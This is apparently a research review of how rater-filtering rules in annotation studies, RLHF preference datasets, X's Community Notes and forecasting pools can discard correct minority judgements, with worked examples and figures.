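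Dutta and colleagues argue that their filter is better than CrowdTruth. After removing inconsistent raters, they used the language model to predict what Democrats, Republicans and independents found offensive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions scored about 0.03 higher than after CrowdTruth filtering in the first dataset and 0.10 to 0.17 higher in the second. But they had used the same model to select which raters to keep, so the higher scores are not surprising. An expert who relies on distinctions that the model cannot detect would look inconsistent. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their filter cannot reliably separate justified disagreement from real inconsistency.

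Raters' consistency can also be related to the ratings they give. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, grouped these requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so an organiser who kept only those people would get a dataset with higher harm ratings.

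Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, counting an answer above 50 as a verdict of harmful. Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They drew panels of five raters from the whole group, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. Panels from the consistent half reversed the whole-group verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%), and panels from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. The published 18.6% matches the two counts added together. They give no figure for panels drawn from a random half of the raters, which would show how many verdicts reverse simply because the raters changed, regardless of their consistency.

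Their measure can also penalise careful reading. Suppose five requests concern self-harm, ranging from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions. A rater who gives all five a 90 looks perfectly consistent, while one who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks inconsistent, even though the second rater may be the only one who noticed the differences. This could happen in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful.

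Repeated ratings of the same response provide better evidence that a rating is unreliable. In PRISM, another collection of ratings of AI responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same rater gave identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of geocaching's rules at both 89 and 15. In each case, at least one score must be a poor measure of the response, whatever other raters thought.

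Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% would add about 5% to the cost. A strict consistency cutoff could still remove many ordinary raters, since inconsistency was common. When people rated two requests that meant the same thing in different words, their ratings differed by more than 30 points about one time in six.

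### Minority labels for sexism and hate speech

The harm a filter does depends partly on whether the labels it discards were justified. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined this in two collections of social media posts that raters had labelled for sexism. They drew 100 disputed posts from each collection, and an expert judged whether the minority's label was reasonably justified or a mistake. The expert found it justified in 69% of cases in one collection and 76% in the other.

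Some disputes were about whether a compliment, such as comparing women to delicate flowers, is sexist. Others arose because several labels fitted the same post but raters could choose only one. A majority vote on such a post discards a reasonable answer, though the one it keeps may be just as reasonable.

One of the collections had labels for 11 kinds of sexism. For each post, Pandya and colleagues compared the majority label with the minority label, the one the fewest raters chose. Five kinds that are harder to recognise or more harmful, including condescending advice and backhanded compliments, made up 26% of the minority labels and 11% of the majority labels. The researchers conclude that minority labels often capture forms of sexism that most raters overlook.

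The percentages alone are weak support for that conclusion, because choosing the least popular label favours rare categories even if the minority clicked at random. The expert labels for the same collection are also evidence against it. The five kinds made up 12% of the expert labels, close to the majority's figure. Across all 11 kinds, the majority label matched the expert label on 84% of posts, compared with 31% for the minority label. The expert's review of disputed posts is better evidence that the minority had reasons for their labels, but that doesn't mean their labels were the best ones.

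In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for signs of carelessness in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, the workers disagreed about 950 posts. On 43% of these, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

The workers had also highlighted the words that led to their choice. On posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive", the words highlighted by two workers overlapped by 59% on average when they chose different labels, compared with 57% when they chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This suggests that the workers had read the posts with equal care but drew the line in different places. But with only three workers per post, Muhumuza and colleagues could not rule out that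 some dissenters had made a mistake.

They then tested whether keeping the dissenting votes improves a model. One model learned from the majority labels and another from the full split of votes, so that a two-to-one vote counted as 67% and 33%. The two were equally accurate, at about 80% on posts that workers had agreed on and 58% on disputed ones. But when the second model misclassified a post on the border between hateful and offensive, it was less confident, at 65% compared with 71% for the first.

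### When treating dissent as error costs little

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) counts every answer that differs from the majority as an error and tries to avoid paying for it. Its method estimates how likely a worker is to disagree with the majority, based on the worker's record and how much people have disagreed about the image. If disagreement is likely, the method cancels the task before the worker sees it, but only when the question already has at least three answers and less than 20% of them dissent.

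A simulation tested the method on about a million answers to simple questions about street images, such as whether an object is a human being or is on a bicycle. The method cancelled 35% of the answers, saved about 92 hours of work and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged.

The assumption is reasonable for this kind of task. Workers took about 0.9 seconds per answer and disagreed with the majority only 4.2% of the time. If these were independent mistakes, a majority of five would be wrong on fewer than one question in a thousand. Almost anyone can recognise a bicycle, so there is little specialist knowledge to lose. The method also collects more answers when workers disagree, unlike filters that discard disputed items.

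However, the 99.9% measures agreement with the original majority, not with the truth. For some questions, workers had to judge whether a figure was a statue, a picture on a poster or a reflection in a window. A worker who spotted a reflection that the others missed would count as wrong. Workers may well share mistakes like missing a reflection, since differences between images predicted dissent better than differences between workers did. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that dissenting answers can contain useful information, but they take the majority label as correct because they aim to reproduce it more cheaply.

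The method also cancels mostly the same people's answers. When it cancelled 35% of answers, nine of 87 workers lost more than half of their tasks, while 19 lost none. This may do little harm when the task is to spot pedestrians, but on specialist work the same rule could take most tasks away from the people who know enough to disagree, and give them a reason to leave.

### The expertise of the people removed

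No published study appears to compare how much the removed raters knew with how much the kept raters knew. Most of the tasks above ask for opinions about safety, offence or harm, so the studies show that filtering removes disagreement but don't show that it removes knowledge. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) similarly argues that only some raters who dissent on hate speech are better informed or have a special stake in the question.

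A direct study would have to give raters a test with known answers, run a filter on their other work and compare the test scores of the raters it removed with those of the raters it kept. It would also need the rejected answers and a record of who gave them. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, urges organisers to document raters' backgrounds and training because subject knowledge strongly affects label quality. In the closest existing result, from Berti-Equille, the Dawid-Skene method tended to rank the most accurate AI agents lowest.

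Education is a rough substitute for expertise, because a degree is weak evidence that someone can judge a particular request. In the one available comparison, Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from personal characteristics and found that education made almost no difference. Li and colleagues' results are indirect evidence that a consistency filter might remove educated people more often, since more educated people gave lower harm ratings and the raters who looked more consistent gave higher ones. Ghafouri and colleagues did not run the same test for an agreement filter.

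*CleanPatrick* (2025), a test of methods for finding faults in image collections, had medical crowd workers and three experienced dermatologists check the same images. The crowd agreed with the majority of the dermatologists on 96% of the easy checks, which were whether an image was off-topic or nearly identical to another, but on only 67% of the checks for wrong labels. Someone who always sided with the dermatologists' majority would easily pass a rule requiring 70% agreement with the crowd on the easy checks, but would fail it on wrong labels, the check that most needs medical knowledge. The dermatologists also disagreed with one another most about wrong labels, so the crowd may have been right in some of the cases where it differed from them.

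## How deployed feedback systems select and weight their raters

Some organisations that run large feedback systems publish their rules for screening people and answers. OpenAI and NVIDIA have described how they chose raters and filtered comparisons of language model responses. X has published the code behind Community Notes, its crowdsourced fact-checking programme. Anyone can use these rules to work out what would happen to a contributor who is right when the others are wrong. The documents don't show how often contributors are in that position, so we can't tell from them how much knowledge the rules have excluded.

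### Hiring raters who agree with the researchers

The best-known hiring test for raters is the one used for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the researchers chose contractors from Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked responses to the same prompt, and the researchers checked how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which were scored out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for writing.

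The researchers wanted raters who would notice sensitive content, because users' prompts covered a wide range of subjects. The researchers' own labels were a reasonable standard for that purpose, since the raters were, in Coyne's terms, extending the designers' judgement. This defence is weaker for the ranking test, because the quality of a response depends partly on whether its facts are right.

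A rater who always picks the better of two responses agrees with the researchers exactly as often as the researchers are right. If the researchers are right 90% of the time, this rater scores 90% and passes easily. On specialised prompts where the researchers are right only 70% of the time, the same rater scores 70% and misses the cutoff, while someone who shares all the researchers' mistakes scores 100%. Ouyang and colleagues tested applicants on prompts that users had submitted to OpenAI, so their own accuracy was probably closer to 90% in most cases. Their cutoffs were also soft, so they could still hire someone who fell slightly short.

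The instructions could also keep raters from applying what they knew. For the training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, though they reversed this order for the final evaluations. A rater who found a factual error in an otherwise helpful response might therefore have had to prefer that response anyway.

Nineteen of the raters answered a survey about their backgrounds. About nine in ten had a degree and none had a doctorate. There are no matching figures for rejected applicants, so the survey doesn't show whether the test favoured or excluded better-educated people.

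### Keeping the three closest answers

Developers can filter ratings after hiring raters, as NVIDIA did for its *HelpSteer2* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three people scored each AI response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. If their scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored the response, and NVIDIA's team kept only the three scores closest to one another. The vendor, Scale AI, removed the work of raters whom it did not trust or who consistently had low agreement with others. The team then dropped the samples whose remaining scores still differed by more than 2 points, which were about 10% of the total. Altogether, the team and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations.

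Suppose two raters give a response a 4, while a third notices a serious error and gives it a 1. The 3-point gap brings in two more raters. If both notice the error and give a 1, the system keeps the three 1s. If either misses it and gives a 4, the system keeps three 4s and the record shows no disagreement. When one rater in five would notice the error, the chance that both new raters do is 4%.

If the third rater had given a 2, the gap would have been small enough to keep all three scores, and the average would have been 3.3. The rule therefore keeps mild dissent but usually discards strong dissent, even though a serious error justifies a very low score.

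Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) later released the same project's direct comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team again kept the three closest ratings for each task, and dropped the 10% of tasks where those three spanned more than 2 points. They then rounded the average of the three to a whole number, and excluded from training the 22% of samples whose average rounded to 0.

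The table shows what this rule does when the second response contains an error that some raters notice.

| Raters' answers | Three closest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, −3 | 2, 2, 2 | The second response counts as better, with no sign of dissent |
| 2, 2, −3 | 2, 2, −3 | The answers span 5 points, so the team drops the task |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | The average rounds to 0, so the team leaves the pair out of training |
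| 2, 2, −2, −2, −3 | −2, −2, −3 | The first response counts as better |

Under the rule, the reward model trains only on pairs for which all the remaining raters chose the same response. Two raters who prefer different responses are within 2 points of each other only if one answers 1 and the other −1. Three answers split between 1 and −1 average either 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0, so the pair is left out. A correct lone dissenter can therefore sometimes keep a pair out of the training data, but can't make the model less certain about a pair that stays in.

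Filtering also makes the data look more reliable. Agreement in the raw comparisons was 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.843 after the team selected the three closest answers and dropped the most disputed tasks, and to 0.878 after they removed the averages of 0. As with the ratings of virtual try-on images, the increase doesn't show that the remaining answers were more accurate.

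Other preference data contain a lot of disagreement to remove. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. Their preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs, and the same kind of kappa was only 0.268.

The argument for the filter is that inconsistent scores can make it harder to train a reward model to recognize good responses. Wang and colleagues report that agreement between raters was crucial for training in their early trials. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 chose the better response 88.8% of the time on a standard test called RewardBench. The same base model scored 79.1% when trained on Open Assistant, an earlier public dataset. But the two datasets also had different prompts, responses and raters, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

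The team also reduced the risk of losing expert knowledge by removing prompts that their raters were unlikely to understand. They excluded prompts in languages other than English and most that contained computer code.

### Hiring specialists and keeping the filter

For the next dataset, NVIDIA restored those subjects and hired raters who knew them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required a relevant degree for science and mathematics tasks, work experience in software engineering for coding tasks, and fluency for tasks in other languages. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the internet to check facts but couldn't use language models.

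Hiring specialists changes what the majority knows. If all ten people who translated *Gift* had spoken German, the correct answer would have won without special protection for dissent. But the team applied the same three-closest rule to the specialists, so an expert in a narrow part of a field can still lose to colleagues with more general training.

The team gives two reasons why its published procedure drops pairs with large disagreements: the task may have been too subjective, or some raters may have missed something important. In the second case, the dissenter could be the one who noticed it. Raters had to explain each choice in one or two sentences, so a reviewer could often have found out which side had missed something instead of dropping the pair.

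Raters could answer that neither response was valid. For the 2024 comparisons, the team excluded such answers but could still use the other raters' choices. For the 2025 dataset, one such answer removed the whole pair, which gave a lone dissenter more power. A German speaker who saw two responses that both translated *Gift* as "present" could therefore stop the model from learning from either, but could not add the correct translation. A careless rater could also remove a good pair.

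Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025, directly or through vendors. They also describe human feedback as especially important for tasks where a program can't easily check the answer, unlike many tasks in mathematics or programming. Organisers will also find it hardest to write gold questions for these tasks, so they may rely more on agreement among raters.

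Most developers publish less detail than NVIDIA. Coyne surveyed landmark papers on human feedback in 2026 and found that technical reports often explain choices about raters only partly or not at all. NVIDIA's rule is therefore weak evidence of what other developers do now.

### Flipping labels that contradict trained models

A developer can also keep a comparison but reverse its dissenting label. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), a separate team mostly at Fudan University, tested this on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the response the rater rejected from the score of the one the rater chose, then averaged the result over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning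 that the models scored the rejected response higher on average. The team treated the 20% of pairs with the lowest averages as mistakes and flipped their labels.

Many of these labels probably were mistakes. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time, and even OpenAI's screened raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. As a check, the Fudan team had GPT-4 judge pairs held out of training. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Flipping the suspect labels also improved the reward model's accuracy on the team's validation data.

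But suppose raters usually prefer the longer of two medical answers, and one pharmacist chooses the shorter because the longer gives a dangerous dose. If the ten models learn the general preference for length, they will all score the longer answer higher, and the procedure will flip the pharmacist's label. The next reward model will then be trained to favor the answer with the dangerous dose. Flipping the label is worse than deleting it because it adds a wrong vote as well as removing a correct one. Using ten models offers little protection because they all learned from the same labels.

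Even if GPT-4 were always right, flipping the lowest 500 pairs would have made about 82 correct labels wrong. GPT-4 may also share some of the reward models' mistakes, which would make the true number higher.

The results also depend on the test. The models trained without flipping did better on the original validation set, which humans had labelled. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models had learned the noise in the human labels, and they give more weight to two other sets that used GPT-4's judgements. They may well be right about most of the labels, but a test based on GPT-4's judgements will also count it as an improvement when a model switches from a correct human judgement to GPT-4's incorrect one.

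The team also tried label smoothing, a milder correction that lowers the reward model's confidence in a suspect label without reversing it. The pharmacist's comparison would still favour the right dose, but more weakly. Smoothing combined with another adjustment also gave stable results on all three validation sets, so developers may be able to limit the effect of bad labels without turning correct dissent into support for an error.

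### Trained and external raters

The Chinese company Baichuan AI compared the judgements of raters with different amounts of training (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*). Two groups judged 209 pairs of responses on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, either choosing the better response or calling the two equal. One group consisted of highly educated employees who had completed several rounds of annotation training, and the other of people the company hired from the general public.

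The groups gave the same answer on 70% of pairs. They chose opposite responses on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other called a tie. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a difference existed or mattered.

The study also compared both groups with GPT-4, which agreed with the trained group on 64% of 85 cases and with the external group on 44%. The company's staff had picked these cases mainly because the two human groups disagreed on them, so the figures don't measure how often GPT-4 would agree with either group on ordinary tasks. For the same reason, the 64% isn't comparable with the 70% from the larger test, although the main text sets them side by side and describes the difference as a drop in consistency.

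In about eight of the 85 cases (9%), the trained group disagreed with both GPT-4 and the external group. An agreement filter could have removed the trained group's answers in such cases. No one established which answers were correct, so the study can't show whether the removed answers would have been right or wrong. The trained raters specialized in annotation and not necessarily in the subjects of the prompts, although the main text calls them domain experts.

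### Prompts with several acceptable responses

Sometimes several responses to the same question are worth keeping. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Malaysia, where people from different regions and communities may reasonably give different answers. One of its examples is the year of independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined Malaya.

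The researchers used discussions on Malaysian websites to write prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models each responded to every prompt. Three participants then marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable and explained why. They could accept any number of the three responses, including none. The final data covered 107 prompts and 20 participants.

On 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. A developer that keeps only the most accepted response to each of these prompts will discard another that most raters also accepted. The loss was greatest for responses shown in the third position, where only 39 of 193 acceptances were for a response that won its prompt.

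The 79% is almost exactly what chance would produce among people who accept most responses, so it is not evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or about 65%. If each judgement had been an independent random event with that probability of acceptance, a response would have won majority support about 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such responses.

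Chua and colleagues offer other evidence that participants did not accept responses indiscriminately. Those who accepted more responses were no less likely to choose responses that others supported, and their written reasons often referred to local customs or practical concerns. In one case, all three participants accepted practical advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two also accepted a response that balanced moral principle against career obligations. The participants' reasons support the claim that a discarded response can have merit, though they come from selected examples.

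The researchers asked people what they found acceptable, so the study measures a loss of acceptable alternatives more directly than a loss of knowledge. It also shows how small panels can miss informed people. Participants were assigned to prompts at random, so three people from elsewhere might have judged a question about Sabah or Sarawak. The researchers selected 44 people to cover a range of communities and ages, but incomplete work, quality checks and problems with matching records reduced the group to 20. The published account doesn't report how many people each step removed, or whether those people would have judged the responses differently.

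### How Community Notes scores a note

In Community Notes, contributors write notes that add context to posts on X, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X says a note appears publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful.

The system infers these points of view from past ratings. As the explainer *Community Notes by X* describes, it turns the three possible ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one as a sum of four terms:

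predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous rater u tends to be. The last term accounts for political or similar leanings, with f_u as the rater's position and f_n as how strongly the note appeals to one side. The note's own helpfulness is i_n, which must exceed a threshold before the note is shown. The program chooses the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is lighter for the last term than for the others, so that the program explains as much as possible by viewpoint before it raises i_n.

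A simplified example shows how this differs from majority rule. Suppose 70 raters lean one way (f_u = 1) and 30 the other (f_u = −1), and all are equally generous. Without the penalties, a note's score depends on the average of the two sides' support, regardless of how many raters each side has.

| Note | Larger side: helpful | Smaller side: helpful | Support among all raters | Average of the two sides |
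|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan attack | 63 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 66% | 50% |
| Modest correction | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 60% |
| Note with an error that few people notice | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 90% | 90% |

Majority rule would rank the partisan attack above the modest correction, while Community Notes would do the reverse. The Community Notes method protects the smaller side from being outvoted and makes it harder for a large group with the same political belief to publish an error its members share.

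It does not protect people whose knowledge is unrelated to their politics. In the last row, the ten raters who reject the note might be doctors who know it misstates a drug's effects. Seven belong to one side and three to the other, so their dissent lowers both sides' support equally. The note still scores far above the other two because the other raters on both sides share the error.

A separate rule might help the doctors. Raters can mark a note "Incorrect", and *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the system's documentation, describes a higher threshold for notes on which such marks are "surprisingly popular" among people whom the model predicted would not use them. If the model predicted that 2% of these raters would mark the note as incorrect and 10% did, their dissent could count for more than ten ordinary votes. The rule resembles the surprisingly popular method of Prelec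 and colleagues, except that a model makes the predictions. It can help informed people block a false note, but not publish a true one that most raters reject.

### How Community Notes scores its raters

Community Notes scores its notes twice. After the first round, it gives each contributor a rater helpfulness score based on how well their ratings matched the outcomes that the algorithm assigned. The second round produces the final result. According to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, as it stood in September 2024, this round includes only contributors who have at least ten ratings on notes with at least five ratings each, at least one rating that counts towards their own score, and a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66.

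The cutoff works much like one pass of the Dawid-Skene method: it uses provisional answers to judge the people who gave them. Because these provisional answers already require support from several viewpoints, belonging to the smaller political side is less of a disadvantage than under Dawid-Skene. The main model gives contributors who pass the cutoff equal influence on a note's helpfulness, apart from the adjustments for generosity and viewpoint.

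Suppose the score is simply the share of a doctor's ratings that match the outcome. The doctor matches it on 18 of 20 ordinary notes, but on only one of ten medical notes that most contributors get wrong. The score is 19 out of 30, or 0.63, so the second round excludes all 30 ratings, including those on ordinary notes. If the doctor had rated 40 ordinary notes and matched the outcome on 36, the score would have been 37 out of 50, or 0.74, and all the ratings would have counted.

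Specialists who rate only notes in their own field are therefore most at risk if most contributors make mistakes in that field. The doctor's removal is less complete than that of a rater whose work is deleted from a dataset, because X still counts the doctor's ratings in the first round and publishes them.

The scores give contributors a reason to predict the outcome instead of saying what they know. New contributors can only rate notes until their "rating impact" reaches 5, after which they can also write them. It rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. A doctor who expects other raters to miss an error can protect their score by agreeing with them or leaving the note unrated, much as in Della Penna and Reid's game.

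X defends the filter by saying that it improves the ranking of notes and makes manipulation harder. In Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors*, researchers describe one attempt at manipulation, in which the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers urged them to rate down a note that corrected one of the owner's posts. The note had been rated helpful about three hours after it was proposed, but lost that status after about a day. The researchers found at least 20 other instances in which this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

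A cutoff can limit such campaigns, because people who repeatedly reject notes that others find helpful will lose their influence. It works less well if a campaign is large enough to change the outcome, because its members' ratings will then match the result, and the cutoff can't distinguish them from informed contributors who persuaded the rest.

### Which notes and contributors drop out

Unlike majority rule, requiring agreement across viewpoints keeps a correct note hidden if one side consistently rejects it, however strong its evidence. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 135 million ratings, covering all 1.9 million notes rated by March 2025. They compared the ratings with independent estimates of political positions in 13 countries, and concluded that the system's design makes it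 act too rarely on divisive posts. The study provides evidence about which notes the rule holds back, but doesn't measure the expertise of the contributors who supported them.

There is less evidence about the people the cutoff removes. *Community Notes by X* reports that the documents do not show how strict the filter is in practice. A rule that excludes scores below 0.66 might remove a few saboteurs or a large share of contributors, depending on how the scores are distributed.

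Contributors may also leave by choice. In December 2025, the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, published comments on such programmes. In one, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, reported stagnating participation and weak incentives to contribute. Low participation doesn't show that the best-informed people are the ones leaving, since contributors may also stop because their notes appear too late or not at all. The institute found that notes were slow to appear, and X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 after similar criticism.

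Because X publishes its code, notes, ratings and enrolment data, researchers could recalculate the scores and count the people below the cutoff. They would also need an independent test of knowledge to find out whether those people knew more than the others. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule, under which people who have disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful. But Meta does not publish the equivalent code and data, so outsiders cannot count the contributors whose ratings it discounts.

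## Outliers and weights in forecasting pools

Unlike Community Notes, forecasting has an independent test of knowledge, because organisers can eventually check predictions against what happened. They can therefore judge people by results instead of by agreement. In one large tournament, pools of people chosen for their past accuracy had about a fifth less error than much larger pools of ordinary forecasters. But a good record on one subject may not carry over to another, and the forecasters with the best records were among those who most underestimated recent progress in AI.

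### What trimming gains and risks

The mean of a set of forecasts is their sum divided by their number. The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are in order, or the mean of the middle two if there is an even number. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of forecasts from each end and averages the rest, so it is a form of item-level outlier removal.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a forecast p on a yes-or-no question it is

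(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.

Suppose eight forecasters give an event a 5% chance, one gives it 60% and one gives it 70%. The mean is 17%. Trimming two forecasts from each end removes both high ones and two of the 5% ones, so the trimmed mean is 5%, the same as the median.

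| Pooled forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 17% | 0.689 | 0.029 |
| Trimmed mean or median, 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 |

If the true chance is q, the expected score is 0.0289 + 0.66q for the mean and 0.0025 + 0.9q for the trimmed mean. Trimming is therefore better only when the true chance is below 11%, halfway between the two forecasts, so an organiser who trims in effect assumes that the two high forecasters know very little.

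A short record won't show whether the bet is good. If the true chance is 17%, the mean is exactly right, but the trimmed mean scores better on the 83% of questions where the event doesn't happen. Over ten such questions, trimming still has a 47% chance of the better total. It takes roughly 100 questions for that chance to fall to about 4%.

The case for the median is strongest when outliers are accidents. If nine people say 5% and a tenth types 95% by mistake, the mean rises to 14% and the median doesn't move. Evidence from real forecasts supports pooling in general more than it supports discounting outliers. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) made predictions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions with known outcomes. The median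 forecast was more accurate than individual participants by about one standard deviation, but that comparison doesn't show whether it beat the mean. There was only weak evidence that the median beat a rule that always predicted no change, and none that it beat a simple extrapolation of past trends.

Large pools also tend to be well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A pool can be well calibrated overall and still ignore someone who knows the answer to a particular question.

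### Weights from past accuracy

Organisers who keep records can use them to judge whether an outlier is informed. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, invited the top 2% of its forecasters each season to become superforecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared these elite forecasters with everyone else on 136 questions in the fourth season. Some forecasters traded in a prediction market, where the price served as the forecast. Others stated probabilities and discussed them in teams, and an algorithm combined the probabilities. The table gives the Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

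| System | Elite forecasters | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |
| Team forecasts | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |

The elite groups had 21% less error, although they were less than a third of the size. The difference between markets and team forecasts could be due to chance, and that comparison is also less reliable because elite forecasters had partly chosen which system to join.

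The team algorithm gave most weight to people with good records, so an outlier's influence on the pooled forecast depended on who had been right before. Among ordinary forecasters, the most accurate person had about 16 times the weight of someone with median accuracy. In the example of ten forecasters above, giving the person who said 70% a weight of 16 and everyone else a weight of 1 raises the pooled forecast from 17% to 49%. Giving the weight of 16 to one of the eight who said 5% instead lowers it to 10%.

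Choosing the right forecasters mattered more than choosing the right weights. A plain average of the elite teams' forecasts had 15% less error than the fully weighted average of the ordinary teams' forecasts. The elite teams were no better calibrated, so their advantage apparently didn't come just from stating their confidence more carefully. They were better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, scoring 0.44 against the ordinary teams' 0.37.

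A forecaster's track record is a better guide to accuracy than credentials. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier findings that education, professional experience and eminence have surprisingly little relation to forecasting accuracy, and that the elite teams outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Access to private information evidently doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

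The drawback is that a track record takes a long time to build. The first three seasons had 346 resolved questions in total, and forecasters qualified as elite by finishing near the top over a whole season. In the fourth season, 62% of the ordinary forecasters had only just joined. A newcomer with exceptional knowledge would have had little weight until the questions where that knowledge mattered had closed. The algorithm reduced this problem slightly by also giving weight to scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, which organisers can collect on the first day.

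AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Selection helps with them too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared bots with ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, effectively a tie, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

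### Weights from what each person adds

Weighting forecasters by accuracy rewards them for being right on their own, but an organiser wants to know whether they improve the pool. In 2015, Budescu and Chen proposed measuring this directly. A forecaster's contribution is how much worse the pool's score becomes when the pooled forecast is recalculated without them. Forecasters with positive contributions receive weight.

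The two measures can give conflicting results for the same person. Suppose the true chance in the example is 20%. The forecaster who said 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for someone who said 5%. The mean of all ten forecasts has an expected score of 0.161. Without the 70% forecast, the mean would be 11% and its expected score 0.168. Including the least accurate forecaster therefore improves the pool's accuracy, because all the other forecasts except the 60% one are too low. Including the 70% forecast improves the mean whenever the true chance is above about 14%.

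Contribution weights can therefore preserve the influence of a dissenter who is right about the direction but wrong about the size, whom trimming and accuracy weights would both discount. They also give little credit to someone who repeats the pool's forecast. In practice, weighting by accuracy and weighting by contribution often favor similar people. Atanasov and colleagues cite Budescu and Chen for the finding that top performers also tend to improve the pool. Like accuracy weights, contribution weights can be calculated only after outcomes are known, and over a few questions they depend heavily on luck.

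### Pushing the average away from 50%

Averages are often too cautious. Suppose two people start from even odds, find separate pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at about 84%. Organisers correct for this by extremising, which moves the average p̄ towards 0% or 100%:

p̂ = p̄^a / (p̄^a + (1 − p̄)^a)

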